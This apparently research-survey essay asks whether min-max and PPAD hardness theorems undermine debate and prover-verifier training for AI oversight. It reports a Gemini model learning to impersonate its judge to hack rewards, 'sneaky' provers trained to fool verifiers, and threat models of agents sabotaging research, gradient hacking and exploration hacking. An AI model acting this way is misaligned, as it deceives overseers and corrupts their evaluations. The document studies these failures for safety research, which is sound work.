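# Whether worst-case min-max hardness bears on debate and prover-verifier training

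## Debate, prover-verifier games and how they are trained

Scalable oversight is AI safety research on how to supervise AI systems on tasks that the supervisor cannot check unaided. Two of its main proposals, debate and prover-verifier games, make supervision a contest between AI models. One model gives an answer, an opponent looks for a flaw in it or tries to get a false answer accepted, and a weaker judge decides who gets the reward. Researchers hope that with enough training, correct answers will earn the most reward. Since 2021, however, computer scientists have proved, under standard assumptions, that no efficient method can find even a local equilibrium (a point where neither player gains by a small change) in every game of this general form. The implications for oversight depend on how debate and prover-verifier games work and on what "every game" covers.

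### Why a weak judge needs help

In ordinary reinforcement learning from feedback, a language model answers a question and a human or another model scores the answer. A training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make high-scoring answers more likely. The method therefore depends on accurate scores. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, point out that humans may be unable to judge efficiently whether a superhuman system has acted well, or even whether its justification is valid. Training also teaches the model to exploit errors that the judge makes regularly, because answers that exploit them are rewarded.

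Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics problems, with a smaller Gemini model as a fixed judge. With no critic present, the reward rose while the share of correct answers fell. Among other tricks, the model learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or the absent critic, and 30% of the way through training it did so about 90% of the time.

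It also matters which kind of error the judge makes. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that rejecting a good answer only withholds a reward, whereas accepting a bad one teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable. In their tests on programming and logic problems, adding a critic reduced wrongly accepted answers in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them.

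### The rules of debate

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a game with two debaters and a judge. Both debaters see a question, and each states an answer (they may agree). They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and the judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss. Only the debaters learn from the result; the judge is a human, or a model that imitates human verdicts. After training, users can take the opening answer without running the debate.

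The proposal rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If that holds, a short exchange can replace a long argument. The full case for an answer is a tree of points and counterpoints, far too large for a person to read, but two strong debaters will steer towards the branch where the answer is weakest. Irving and his co-authors compare this with Go, where an amateur who cannot evaluate the moves can still count the final score.

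*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from software. A debater, Alice, submits a large pull request (a set of proposed code changes) and claims that it is correct. Her opponent, Bob, claims that one function returns the wrong value on a certain input. Alice traces the function step by step on that input to show that the value is right. Bob picks out one step, a call to an outside library, and says that the library does not behave as she assumed. Alice cites the library's documentation, and Bob answers that the production system runs a different version from the one documented. The judge can now settle the dispute by checking the version number, without reading the pull request. If Bob is right, he might receive +1 and Alice −1, and if he is wrong, the rewards are reversed. The training algorithm then makes the winner's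 moves more likely and the loser's less likely.

Payoffs can be fractional. Kenton and his co-authors sample the judge's verdict eight times and give Alice the fraction of votes in her favour and Bob the rest, so if Alice wins six votes, she gets 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25. The rewards sum to one instead of zero, but because the total is constant, each player's preferences are the same as in a zero-sum game.

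A single model often plays both sides. Irving and his co-authors recommended this because a debater much stronger than its opponent might tell lies that the opponent cannot refute. In the Gemini experiment, one network received a different prompt for each role, and each role made up about half of every training batch.

### Prover-verifier games

In a prover-verifier game, a verifier that may itself learn takes the judge's role. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) pairs a limited but trusted verifier with a stronger, untrusted prover. The prover sees a yes-or-no problem and sends a message, and the verifier reads both and answers. The verifier is rewarded for answering correctly, while the prover is rewarded for getting the verifier to say "yes", whatever the truth. In one of the paper's tasks, the verifier must determine the colour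 of a small plus sign hidden in an image but can look at only part of the image, and the prover tells it where to look.

These incentives do not make the game zero-sum. Let p be the probability that the verifier assigns to "yes". When the right answer is "yes", both players have the same loss, −log p, so they cooperate. When it is "no", the prover's loss is still −log p but the verifier's is −log(1 − p), so their interests conflict.

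Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to language models and school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. Their prover is one model with two roles. In the "helpful" role it is rewarded for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role for incorrect solutions that do. Training alternates between the verifier and the prover. In each round, a small verifier first learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using known answers and a mixture of solutions from earlier provers, and then the prover trains against it. Both models restart from their original weights every round, so only the verifier's stock of examples accumulates. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) keeps this alternating scheme, but its trained provers are "translators" that work on the output of a separate solver.

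### Training as a min-max problem

Write x for the weights of Alice's network and y for the weights of Bob's. Let f(x, y) be Bob's judged payoff, averaged over the training questions and over the random choices the networks make when they produce text. Because Alice's payoff is −f(x, y), she does well exactly when f is small. Debate training is then an attempt to solve

min over x, max over y of f(x, y).

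Training usually involves estimating from sampled debates how f responds to small changes in the weights, moving x slightly in the direction that lowers f and y slightly in the direction that raises it, and repeating. Well-understood methods would reach the solution if f were convex in x (one valley, with no separate dips to get stuck in) and concave in y (one hill), but f is neither when both players are neural networks.

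When the two players share weights, one update changes both. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that weight sharing is why their helpful prover gets worse towards the end of each round. Prover-verifier games differ further from the min-max formula because each player lowers its own loss. The min-max problem is the special case in which one loss is the negative of the other. A method that solved every two-loss game would therefore solve every min-max problem, so worst-case hardness applies to two-loss games as a class, but this does not show that any particular prover-verifier game is hard.

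### Equilibria, honest and otherwise

Suppose that each debater has only two strategies. The invented numbers below are Bob's average payoffs, and Alice receives the negative.

| | Bob tests the code | Bob bluffs |
|---|---|---|
| Alice submits correct code | −0.6 | −0.8 |
| Alice submits flawed code | +0.8 | −1.0 |

A best response is the strategy that earns a player the most against an opponent's fixed strategy. If Bob bluffs, Alice's best response is flawed code, which gives him a loss of 1.0 instead of 0.8. If he tests, her best response is correct code. Whether the code is correct or flawed, Bob does better by testing. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other. The only one here is for Alice to write correct code and Bob to test it.

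If the judge instead falls for bluffs about correct code, the −0.8 becomes +0.6. When Alice submits correct code, her opponent now does better by bluffing. Alice then does better by switching to flawed code, which leads her opponent to test it, and she returns to correct code. No pair of strategies is stable unless the players randomise, and in the resulting equilibrium Alice submits flawed code 40% of the time. Better training cannot fix this because the problem comes from the judge.

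In a Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader commits to a strategy and the follower then plays a best response. The order can matter a great deal. In the altered table, if neither player randomises, Bob earns +0.6 if Alice commits first and −0.6 if he commits first. Anil and colleagues compared the possible orders for their game. If the verifier commits first, before seeing the problem, the equilibria are exactly the reliable proof-checking schemes. If the prover commits first, its best strategy is to send nothing informative. If they choose simultaneously, a verifier that ignores the prover can be part of a Nash equilibrium, because neither player can set up a useful protocol alone.

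An honest equilibrium is one in which the answers given are correct on almost all questions. Its strategies are whole policies, fixed by network weights, rather than the moves of one debate. Even an honest equilibrium doesn't fully determine how debaters argue. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that debaters who secure the correct verdict can still choose which true claims to present and how to frame them, and can use that freedom to pursue another aim.

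### Existence is one claim, finding is another

Irving and colleagues stated two separate hopes: that debaters tell the truth in every Nash equilibrium, and that some version of gradient descent finds approximate equilibria. They could cite successes in Go and chess for the second hope, but no theory. They also described a possible failure in which both agents become honest and forget how to expose lies because neither is lying, and then one goes back to lying and wins for a while.

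Buhl and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, keep the same separation in their outline of a safety argument. The argument has one claim that training has reached an approximate global equilibrium and another that systems in such equilibria rarely make mistakes. Proofs about debate protocols mostly support the second claim. Kirchner and colleagues prove that a verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibrium corresponds to perfect checkability when the prover can be any function, but they say they have no formal guarantee of finding such an equilibrium efficiently with neural networks.

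Every finite zero-sum table has an equilibrium, and when the table is small, linear programming, a standard technique, can compute one efficiently. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) uses linear programming to generate training labels. But a table for debate training would need a row for every setting of Alice's weights and a column for every setting of Bob's, so it would be too large to write down.

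### P, NP and what optimal debate can decide

Complexity theory sorts problems by how the work grows with the size of the input. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, say n² or n³ steps for an input of size n. NP is the class in which every "yes" has a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. One problem in NP is deciding whether some of the numbers in a list of n add up to a given target. Checking a proposed selection is easy, but there are 2ⁿ selections to search.

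A reduction efficiently translates one problem into another, so that an answer to the second gives an answer to the first. If problem A reduces to problem B, an efficient algorithm for B yields one for A, so B is at least as hard as A. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it. If P and NP differ, as most complexity theorists believe, no NP-hard problem has an efficient algorithm.

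Irving and colleagues used these classes to describe what a polynomial-time judge could decide. Alone, the judge can decide problems in P. With one agent supplying evidence, it can decide problems in NP, where the question is whether there is an x that the judge accepts. With an opponent, the question becomes whether there is an x that the judge accepts whatever the reply y. When the number of turns can grow polynomially, debate with optimal play can decide every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory and no time limit.

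For example, suppose Alice states how many primes lie below some enormous number and how many lie in each half of the range. If her total is false, at least one half-count is false too, and Bob points to it. They keep halving the disputed range until a single number remains, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

The theorem assumes that debaters have unlimited computing power and already play optimally. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) relaxed the first assumption with protocols in which the honest side needs only polynomially many steps. Neither result is about how training would find the optimal strategies.

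### Worst case and average case

Under a worst-case hardness theorem, every efficient algorithm fails on some instance, and that instance may differ from one algorithm to the next. No single finite instance defeats every algorithm, because some program prints the right answer to it, so this kind of hardness is a property of an infinite family of instances.

A problem is hard on average, for a given probability distribution over its instances, if every efficient algorithm fails on a substantial share of the instances drawn from that distribution. The choice of distribution matters for factoring. Finding a factor of a random whole number is usually easy, because trying 2, 3 and 5 as divisors works for about 73% of whole numbers. But the security of the RSA cryptosystem depends on products of two large random primes being hard to factor, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues note in their work on prover-estimator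 debate.

Reductions usually establish worst-case hardness. They build special instances that encode another hard problem, and those instances may look nothing like the ones that arise in practice. For a min-max problem, the instance is the function f. In debate, the judge, the rules, the two network architectures and the set of questions determine f. A worst-case theorem does not establish whether any of the functions on which a training method fails come from a debate.

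## What the min-max hardness theorems prove

Unless P = NP, no efficient method can solve min over x, max over y of f(x, y) exactly for every function f, because the problem includes ordinary nonconvex minimisation as the case where f does not depend on y. The hardness theorems of the 2020s therefore mostly concern an easier goal, which is to find a pair (x, y) where neither the player choosing x nor the player choosing y can do better by taking a small step. Under assumptions that differ from theorem to theorem, no efficient method always finds such a pair, although a single player who only minimises can find the corresponding point efficiently.

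### Approximate stationary points

Suppose that Alice and Bob each control d numbers between 0 and 1, so that x and y are points in the box [0,1]^d. Suppose also that f is smooth, meaning that its slopes are bounded and change at a bounded rate. Let g be the gradient of f in x at the point (x, y), which is the list of slopes in Alice's d coordinates, and let h be the gradient in y. Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries*, call (x, y) an ε-approximate stationary point if

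−g · (x′ − x) ≤ ε and h · (y′ − y) ≤ ε

for every x′ and y′ in the box. The dot multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The left side of the first inequality is therefore the amount by which f would fall if Alice moved to x′ and her present slopes held all the way there. The second inequality limits Bob's gain in the same way. Well inside the box, the inequalities force the slopes to be close to zero. At the edge, a steep slope is acceptable if the player could exploit it only by leaving the box.

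This is a weak test. *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis, 2020) gives the example f = (x − y)², where x and y are numbers between 0 and 1. Alice does best by matching Bob and Bob does best by being far from Alice, so no pair of numbers is an equilibrium. But x = y = 0.5 passes the test because both slopes are zero there, even though Bob could raise f from 0 to 0.25 by moving to 0 or 1. A weak test makes a hardness theorem stronger, because the usual kinds of local equilibrium all pass it and are therefore at least as hard to find.

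Daskalakis and his co-authors prove that deciding whether a global min-max point exists is NP-hard, even if a fixed error is acceptable. Approximate stationary points, however, always exist. The proof uses a map that moves x one gradient step down and y one gradient step up, then returns any coordinate that leaves the box to the nearest edge. This map is continuous and sends the box to itself, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves at least one point where it was. The fixed points of this map are the stationary points. The remaining question is how much computation it takes to find one.

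### Why minimisation is cheap

If Alice plays alone, gradient descent finds a stationary point quickly. Suppose her gradient changes at a rate of at most 1. At a point away from the edges where the gradient has length at least ε, a step of size 1 lowers f by at least ε²/2. If f starts no more than 1 above its minimum, this can happen at most 2/ε² times. For ε = 0.01, that is at most 20,000 steps, regardless of how many weights Alice has.

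The argument depends on f falling at every step, but Bob's steps raise it. Daskalakis and his co-authors illustrate this with long paths on which each move benefits the player who makes it. If both players want f to be small, its value falls all along the path, so the value at a point shows how far along the point is, and the path can never return to its start. If the players are opposed, the same few values can recur along the whole path, and the path can close into a loop. A player then cannot tell from local information how much of the path remains.

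### PPAD and the End-of-the-Line problem

The complexity class PPAD captures searches of this kind. Its defining problem, End-of-the-Line, concerns a network of 2ⁿ points in which each point has at most one arrow in and at most one arrow out. The network is too large to write down, but two short programs compute the next and previous points of any point. Point 0 has an arrow out and none in, and the task is to find another point where a line starts or ends.

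Such a point must exist because the network is finite and the line from point 0 cannot run back into itself, which would give some point two incoming arrows. Following the arrows always finds one, but it can take about 2ⁿ steps, or roughly 10³⁰ when n is 100.

PPAD contains every search problem that reduces to End-of-the-Line. A problem is PPAD-hard if End-of-the-Line reduces to it, and PPAD-complete if it is also in PPAD. Finding an approximate Brouwer fixed point is PPAD-complete, and so is finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game that need not be zero-sum.

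No one has proved that PPAD differs from P, and the two would be equal if P = NP. Researchers believe they differ partly because attempts to find fast algorithms have failed and partly because of a 1989 result about methods that can only evaluate a function, without seeing how it works inside. Any such method needs exponentially many evaluations to find Brouwer fixed points in the worst case. The min-max papers of 2026 still rely on the belief that PPAD differs from P. In October, Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues (2026) called polynomial-time algorithms highly unlikely even for CLS, a class inside PPAD, in *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*.

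### From joint to independent constraints

Daskalakis and colleagues' 2020 PPAD-completeness theorem concerns local min-max equilibria, points at which neither player can gain more than ε by moving a distance of at most δ. It requires δ < √(2ε/L), where L limits how fast the slopes of the objective f change. The problem stays hard when 1/ε, L and the steepest slope grow only polynomially with the dimension d, so the difficulty does not come from very steep slopes or a need for extreme precision.

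But the proof needs joint constraints, under which Alice's position limits where Bob may go, such as a rule that x and y may differ by at most 0.01 in each coordinate. Much of the hardness comes from such constraints. *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024) shows that when the two players face different constraints of this type, the problem is PPAD-hard even if f is bilinear (linear in x for fixed y and linear in y for fixed x). With independent constraints, standard methods solve every bilinear game. Two separately trained networks have independent constraints, since no setting of Alice's weights rules out any setting of Bob's.

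In *The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games*, Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2025) dropped the joint constraints but required the equilibrium to be symmetric, with x = y. They studied symmetric games, in which exchanging the players' positions reverses the payoff, so f(x, y) = −f(y, x). Such a game always has a symmetric equilibrium, but finding one is PPAD-complete even for quadratic f. Unless PPAD = P, no algorithm that both players run from the same starting point can reach equilibrium in polynomial time in every symmetric game. Deciding whether a symmetric game also has an equilibrium with x and y far apart is NP-hard.

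The paper does not discuss debate, but the definition fits one common set-up. When two copies of a network debate in random speaking order, swapping their weights swaps their expected payoffs. Self-play with shared weights is restricted to points where x = y, so it searches for a symmetric equilibrium.

The case of independent constraints with no symmetry requirement remained open until February 2026. Bernasconi and Castiglioni then proved in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* that finding an ε-approximate stationary point on the box is PPAD-hard, again with 1/ε, L and the slopes polynomial in d. Daskalakis and his co-authors had already shown that the problem lies in PPAD.

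The February theorem covers methods that can read the program for f, and it rules out efficient ones only if PPAD ≠ P. In May, Bernasconi and colleagues proved a bound that doesn't need this assumption, for methods that learn about f only by querying its value and gradient. When ε shrinks polynomially with d, every such method needs a number of queries exponential in some power of d in the worst case. The bound holds even with unlimited computing time between queries and access to derivatives up to any fixed order. It also applies to gradient-based training, which has less information because it uses noisy estimates of the gradient. A proof that PPAD = P could therefore allow efficient methods that analyse the code of f, but it would not remove the bound on gradient descent-ascent.

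The functions in both proofs contain whole circuits, but two independent papers of June 2026 show that much simpler functions are also hard. One of them, *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026), proves PPAD-hardness for functions whose terms are single variables or products of two different variables, with each variable in at most three terms. Such functions can still be nonconvex. If Alice controls both x₁ and x₂, the term x₁x₂ curves upwards when she raises the two together and downwards when she raises one and lowers the other.

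Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games*, reach the same conclusion about quadratics and apply it to teams. Linear programming can find a Nash equilibrium when each side has one player, but finding one is PPAD-complete when each side has two players who share a payoff and randomise independently.

The October result of Kalavasis and colleagues concerns the smallest case, in which Alice and Bob each control one number. Any deterministic method needs on the order of 1/√ε queries in the worst case, which is about a thousand, up to a constant factor, when ε is one in a million. They also prove that the problem is CLS-hard when ε may have many digits. CLS contains the problems that have both the line structure of PPAD and a quantity that improves at every step, so CLS-hardness is weaker than PPAD-hardness. Because the slopes change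 at a bounded rate, testing a fine grid of points succeeds with roughly 1/ε² queries. Exponential query counts appear only as the number of dimensions grows.

The table gives query costs under independent constraints. All but the fourth row come from the May paper.

| Shape of f | Queries for an ε-approximate solution |
|---|---|
| Nonconvex, no opponent | About 1/ε² |
| Convex-concave | Polynomial in d and log(1/ε), for a global solution |
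| Nonconvex-concave | Polynomial in d and 1/ε |
| Nonconvex-nonconcave, one number per player | At least about 1/√ε, for deterministic methods |
| Nonconvex-nonconcave, d numbers per player | Exponential in a power of d, if ε shrinks polynomially with d |

"Exponential in a power of d" can mean very slow growth at first. In the May construction, d grows as the twelfth power of the number of nodes in a circuit, and the bound on queries is exponential only in the cube root of the number of nodes, so it is exponential in the 36th root of d. For a trillion weights, that root is about 2.2. The February construction also has extreme constants, including a factor of 2⁻¹⁴⁰ (less than 10⁻⁴²) in its tolerance. Sharper proofs may improve these figures, but the current theorems describe what happens as d grows without limit and give no useful estimate for a network of any particular size.

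### How a circuit becomes a game

Earlier proofs that equilibria are hard to compute rely on imitation. One player earns the most by copying the other, and the proof uses the copy to feed a hard function's output back in as its input. This doesn't work in a zero-sum game, because if one player gains by being near the other, the other gains by moving away. Bernasconi and Castiglioni solved the problem by encoding the information in the distance between the players.

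The hardness proofs start with an End-of-the-Line instance and translate it into two other PPAD-complete problems. Pure-Circuit is a network of logic gates with feedback loops, and the task is to label each node 0, 1 or "undetermined" so that every gate is respected. A NOR gate, for example, must output 1 if both its inputs are 0, and 0 if either input is 1. In LinVI (short for linear variational inequality), the input is a matrix D and a list of numbers c, and the task is to find a point z in a box such that (Dz + c) · (z′ − z) is at least −ε for every z′ in the box.

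Each node of the circuit has its own block of Alice's variables and its own block of Bob's. The squared distance between the two blocks encodes the node's label. A small distance means 0, a large one means 1, and a narrow band in between means "undetermined". For each node, f contains a product s · H. The factor s is the value the node's gate should output, computed smoothly from the distances at the gate's input nodes, and H contains the LinVI instance.

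At a stationary point where s = 0 for some node, the LinVI part has no effect on that node's variables. The remaining terms move one player away from the other and the other toward it, so both move in the same direction and can come to rest only where they meet, possibly at the edge of the box. The distance between them is then small, and the node correctly reads 0.

If s = 1, the LinVI part is active. If the two blocks are far apart, the node has the correct value 1. If they are close together, the gate has failed, but the stationarity inequalities then reduce to the LinVI condition, so Alice's variables at that node contain a solution to the LinVI instance. Every stationary point therefore yields a solution to either Pure-Circuit or LinVI, and either of these yields a solution to End-of-the-Line.

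A node's variables also affect the gates that the node feeds into, which adds an unwanted term to their slopes. The construction therefore gives every block n copies with different offsets, so that in some copies the offset nearly cancels this term. Enough of the copies always do so, because the term grows only with the logarithm of n, while the range of offsets grows in proportion to n.

For the query bound, Bernasconi and colleagues kept this design but changed both ingredients. They added to the circuit a gate whose rule a method can discover only by querying it. They also replaced LinVI with a Brouwer fixed-point problem, because a polynomial number of queries is enough to solve the LinVI instances.

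### Cycling in an easy game

Bernasconi and Castiglioni present their theorem as a fundamental reason why practitioners have trouble training generative adversarial networks (GANs). In a GAN, one network produces images and another tries to tell them from real ones. Training often oscillates instead of settling, but oscillation is weak evidence of hardness because it also occurs in one of the simplest zero-sum games.

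Let f(x, y) = xy, where x and y are single numbers between −1 and 1. The solution is x = y = 0. Alice's slope is y and Bob's is x, so with a step size of 0.1 the simultaneous gradient updates are

x → x − 0.1y, y → y + 0.1x.

The squared distance from the solution becomes (x − 0.1y)² + (y + 0.1x)² = 1.01(x² + y²). As long as the players stay away from the boundary, 100 steps multiply the distance by 1.01⁵⁰, or about 1.64. Starting from (0.5, 0), they spiral outwards, completing a turn about every 63 steps, and are 0.82 from the solution after 100 steps.

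Yet this game is convex-concave, and first-order methods solve all such games efficiently, as Daskalakis and colleagues note. One remedy is to average the positions visited. The first 100 positions in this run average about (−0.04, 0.12), which is 0.13 from the solution, and the average converges to the solution if longer runs use suitably smaller steps. Another remedy is the extragradient method. Each player takes a trial step, then moves from the original position using the slopes at the trial point. Each update multiplies the squared distance to the solution by 0.99² + 0.1² = 0.9901, so 100 updates shrink the distance to about 61% of its initial value.

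Cycling is a property of one algorithm on one game. The hardness theorems cover all efficient algorithms on a family of games, so averaging and extragradient must also fail on some games in that family. An oscillating GAN could be a hard instance or an easy one trained with an unsuitable algorithm.

### What the theorems leave open

All of these are worst-case results, so they leave open how hard typical instances are.

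The theorems also mostly assume a tolerance ε that shrinks as d grows. If ε stays at 0.01 as the networks grow, a polynomial number of queries might be enough, and Bernasconi and colleagues list this as an open problem. Even a positive answer could be useless in practice, because their bound is compatible with a method that needs around d^(1/ε) queries, which is d¹⁰⁰ for ε = 0.01. More is known about two special cases. When f is quadratic and each player chooses a list of probabilities, existing techniques run in quasi-polynomial time at a fixed tolerance, which is more than any polynomial but far less than exponential. For symmetric equilibria, Anagnostides and colleagues (2025) rule out polynomial time even at a fixed tolerance, under further complexity assumptions.

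The theorems don't cover nonconvex-concave problems with independent constraints. A debate would belong to this class if Bob only chose probabilities for a fixed list of objections, because f would then be linear in those probabilities. Efficient methods for this class would still give Alice only a local solution.

The theorems also leave out mixed strategies. They concern stationary points, which fix a single setting of the weights for each player, whereas a mixed strategy randomises over many settings. Randomising makes the game convex-concave, because the expected payoff is linear in each player's probabilities, but the payoff table is too large to write down. Finding an exact mixed equilibrium is still hard in the worst case. If f depends only on x, Alice must put all her probability on global minima of f, and finding one of those is hard in the worst case even without an opponent.

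## The argument from hardness to failed oversight training

The min-max theorems seem to count against debate as a safety method. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. Oversight training is a search for an equilibrium of a nonconvex-nonconcave game over network weights.
2. The argument that the trained models are safe needs training to reach that equilibrium.
3. No efficient method reaches an equilibrium in every such game.
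4. Oversight games are among those on which the training methods in use fail.

If all four are true, training does not reach the equilibrium that the safety argument relies on. The trained models might still answer honestly for some other reason, but the theory of debate would give no grounds for expecting them to.

Only premise 3 comes from the theorems. Bernasconi and Castiglioni touch on premise 1 when they name alignment, alongside GANs, as an application of min-max optimisation, as do Bernasconi and colleagues when they mention recent work on large language models. But premise 1 is only the claim that the problems share a mathematical form. Premise 4 is about particular games, so a proof about arbitrary smooth functions does not settle it.

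### From every game to one game

Premise 3 means that for every efficient method there is some game on which it fails, but the game may differ from method to method. For debate training to be hopeless, every efficient method would have to fail on debate, and this does not follow from the premise. For example, if there were only two methods and three games, one method might fail only on the first game and the other only on the second. Both would then succeed on the third game, which could be debate.

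Diakonikolas (2025), in *Open Problems in Optimization*, makes the order explicit in her definition of oracle complexity. Let q(A, f) be the number of queries that method A makes before it solves the problem f. The complexity of a class of problems is then

min over A, max over f of q(A, f),

where f ranges over the whole class. The hardness theorems show that this number is enormous for smooth min-max problems. Someone training debaters cares about q(A, f) for one method, such as gradient descent-ascent, and one f, the payoff function of that debate. The theorems put no floor under that number. Nor do they put one under the maximum over all debates, since a maximum over a smaller set can be far lower. A proof that debates are hard would need a reduction whose hard instances are themselves debates, with a judge, a set of questions and two networks that together produce f.

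Even specialists have assumed that lower bounds apply more widely than they do. According to Diakonikolas, until recently she and most of her colleagues would have said that solving a zero-sum matrix game to accuracy ε takes about 1/ε multiplications by the payoff matrix. Lower bounds of that size existed for similar problems with a different measure of distance, and for a restricted class of algorithms on matrix games themselves. In September 2025, a new paper showed that fewer multiplications are enough.

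### Where the argument would strike

The argument matters most for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a given setting. Buhl and colleagues sketch one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. Premise 2 holds for their sketch, because its claim that the agent rarely makes mistakes covers only approximate global equilibria. (A safety case that relied on a weaker property, such as low regret, might escape premise 2.)

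Three subclaims support the sketch's claim that training reaches such an equilibrium. One is that there exists a pair of efficient models at an approximate global equilibrium. Buhl and her co-authors want a proof of this for prover-estimator debate, in which one model breaks a claim into subclaims and the other assigns them probabilities. They count the pair as efficient if the estimator needs only a polynomial factor more computation than the prover. Min-max hardness is no obstacle to such a proof, because good networks can exist even if no efficient search finds them. The proof would also distinguish debate from smooth games in general, for which it is NP-hard even to decide whether a global equilibrium exists. It would not show that the models can be found efficiently, and the sketch lists as an open question whether polynomial-time algorithms can construct the debaters.

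Another subclaim is that training has converged to a local equilibrium. The proposed evidence is that further training brings diminishing returns and that the outputs look at least roughly reasonable. The hardness theorems apply most directly to this subclaim, since a stationary point is the weakest kind of local equilibrium. The theorems concern the difficulty of finding such a point, but Daskalakis and colleagues note that anyone who can compute the gradient can efficiently check whether a proposed point is stationary. A developer could therefore, in principle, find out whether training had failed in the way the theorems describe.

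Diminishing returns would be a poor way to tell whether debate training is still improving the models. When two copies of one model debate in random order, each earns zero on average throughout training, whether they are improving, cycling or not changing.

Most of the doubts that Buhl and her co-authors raise are about the remaining subclaim, that the local equilibrium is approximately global. They first need to show that training could find the global equilibrium in a reasonable time. Their evidence, which they call weak, is that equilibria of tabular Stackelberg games can be computed in linear time. If the leader commits to a single row, one pass over the table is enough to find the follower's best column in each row and then the row that leaves the leader best off. But the time is linear in the size of the table, and debate, as they point out, is not tabular. With a vocabulary of 50,000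 tokens there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible messages of 100 tokens, so even a table with one row per opening message would be too large to scan.

The sketch also lists "defeaters", claims that would undermine the evidence if they were true:

- The time needed to reach equilibrium may have bad constants or exponents. A model may have learned from many examples that something is true, and turning that knowledge into a deductive argument might take a very large tree of subclaims.
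- The model might use knowledge of its own loss landscape to steer training, which researchers call gradient hacking. Buhl and her co-authors assume that their system is not capable enough to do this.
- Gradient descent might settle in a local minimum and never reach the global equilibrium. They have no good evidence against this.

They think the main danger is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain actions so that training never reinforces them. They call this ranking "mostly a hunch" and list no evidence for it. To rule the danger out, they would need a guarantee that the model is not passing up large rewards, and they do not yet know how to get one.

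The list omits training that never settles. The authors expect models to approach equilibrium, given enough time, because training rewards good play. The cycling game f(x, y) = xy is a counterexample. Premise 3 means the case for convergence can't rest on a general theorem about training smooth games, so it has to use some property that debates have and the hard games lack.

### The institute's position on guarantees

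The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published its alignment team's research agenda in May 2025. The team wants "asymptotic guarantees", proofs that a system will meet a specification if its training process has enough resources, such as time, network capacity and good human data. It combines these with evidence that the process will converge. The team also says that safety cases of this kind are still far off, and that current theory predicts that debate will not converge to approximate honesty.

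That prediction comes from obfuscated arguments, not from min-max hardness. In some debate games, a dishonest prover can produce in polynomial time an argument that an honest opponent would need exponential time to refute. No network of practical size could then compute the opponent's best reply within a single debate, whatever its weights. Min-max hardness concerns the search for weights, so a protocol could have either problem without the other.

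For training, the agenda calls for some reason to believe that a converged run has reached an equilibrium of the game. According to the agenda, learning theory can show convergence to a near-optimum only if everything is convex. In *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, a talk on the team's work, Pfau (2025) places this approach between pure experiment, which cannot cover every case in advance, and full verification, which seems too hard. Proofs would establish that a method is safe at equilibrium, and measurements would show that training had reached an equilibrium.

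Pfau thinks that showing convergence essentially means blocking exploration hacking. He says that researchers are "pretty far" from training algorithms with evidence that they avoid policies that do this. The min-max theorems describe a failure with a different cause. Two networks can cycle indefinitely even if neither is exploration hacking, so a guarantee against exploration hacking would not by itself guarantee convergence.

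UK AISI's *Learning Theory*, a list of open problems for outside researchers, states premise 2 almost outright. It says that equilibrium proofs about oversight methods guarantee safety only if training sufficiently converges. It asks whether learning theory can detect that a model is stuck at a local minimum. It also asks whether one can derive a critical learning rate for debate that guarantees convergence to an equilibrium where honesty is optimal, a question on which the institute knows of no earlier work.

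In the game f(x, y) = xy, simultaneous gradient steps spiral outwards at any fixed learning rate, however small. The exponential query bound also rules out any schedule of learning rates that works efficiently for all smooth games. An argument that oversight training can succeed would therefore have to rely on specific properties of the judge, the rules or the networks.

### Unbounded weights

Premise 1 is that oversight training has the same form as the problems in the theorems. Every variable in those problems has a bounded range, usually from 0 to 1. Training usually sets no hard limits on a network's weights, which makes it a substantially different problem.

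On an unbounded domain, the natural test for a stationary point is that the gradients in x and y are both shorter than ε. The players' opposed aims no longer affect the test, because players have little to gain from a slope close to zero, whether they want to raise f or lower it. The test is therefore the same as the one for minimising f over x and y together. Hollender and Zampetakis (2023) study that single-player problem in *The Computational Complexity of Finding Stationary Points in Non-Convex Optimization*. Gradient descent solves it in on the order of 1/ε² steps if f is smooth and bounded below. Their paper is not about games, but the result carries over, so Alice and Bob can find a stationary point of the min-max problem efficiently by cooperating to lower f.

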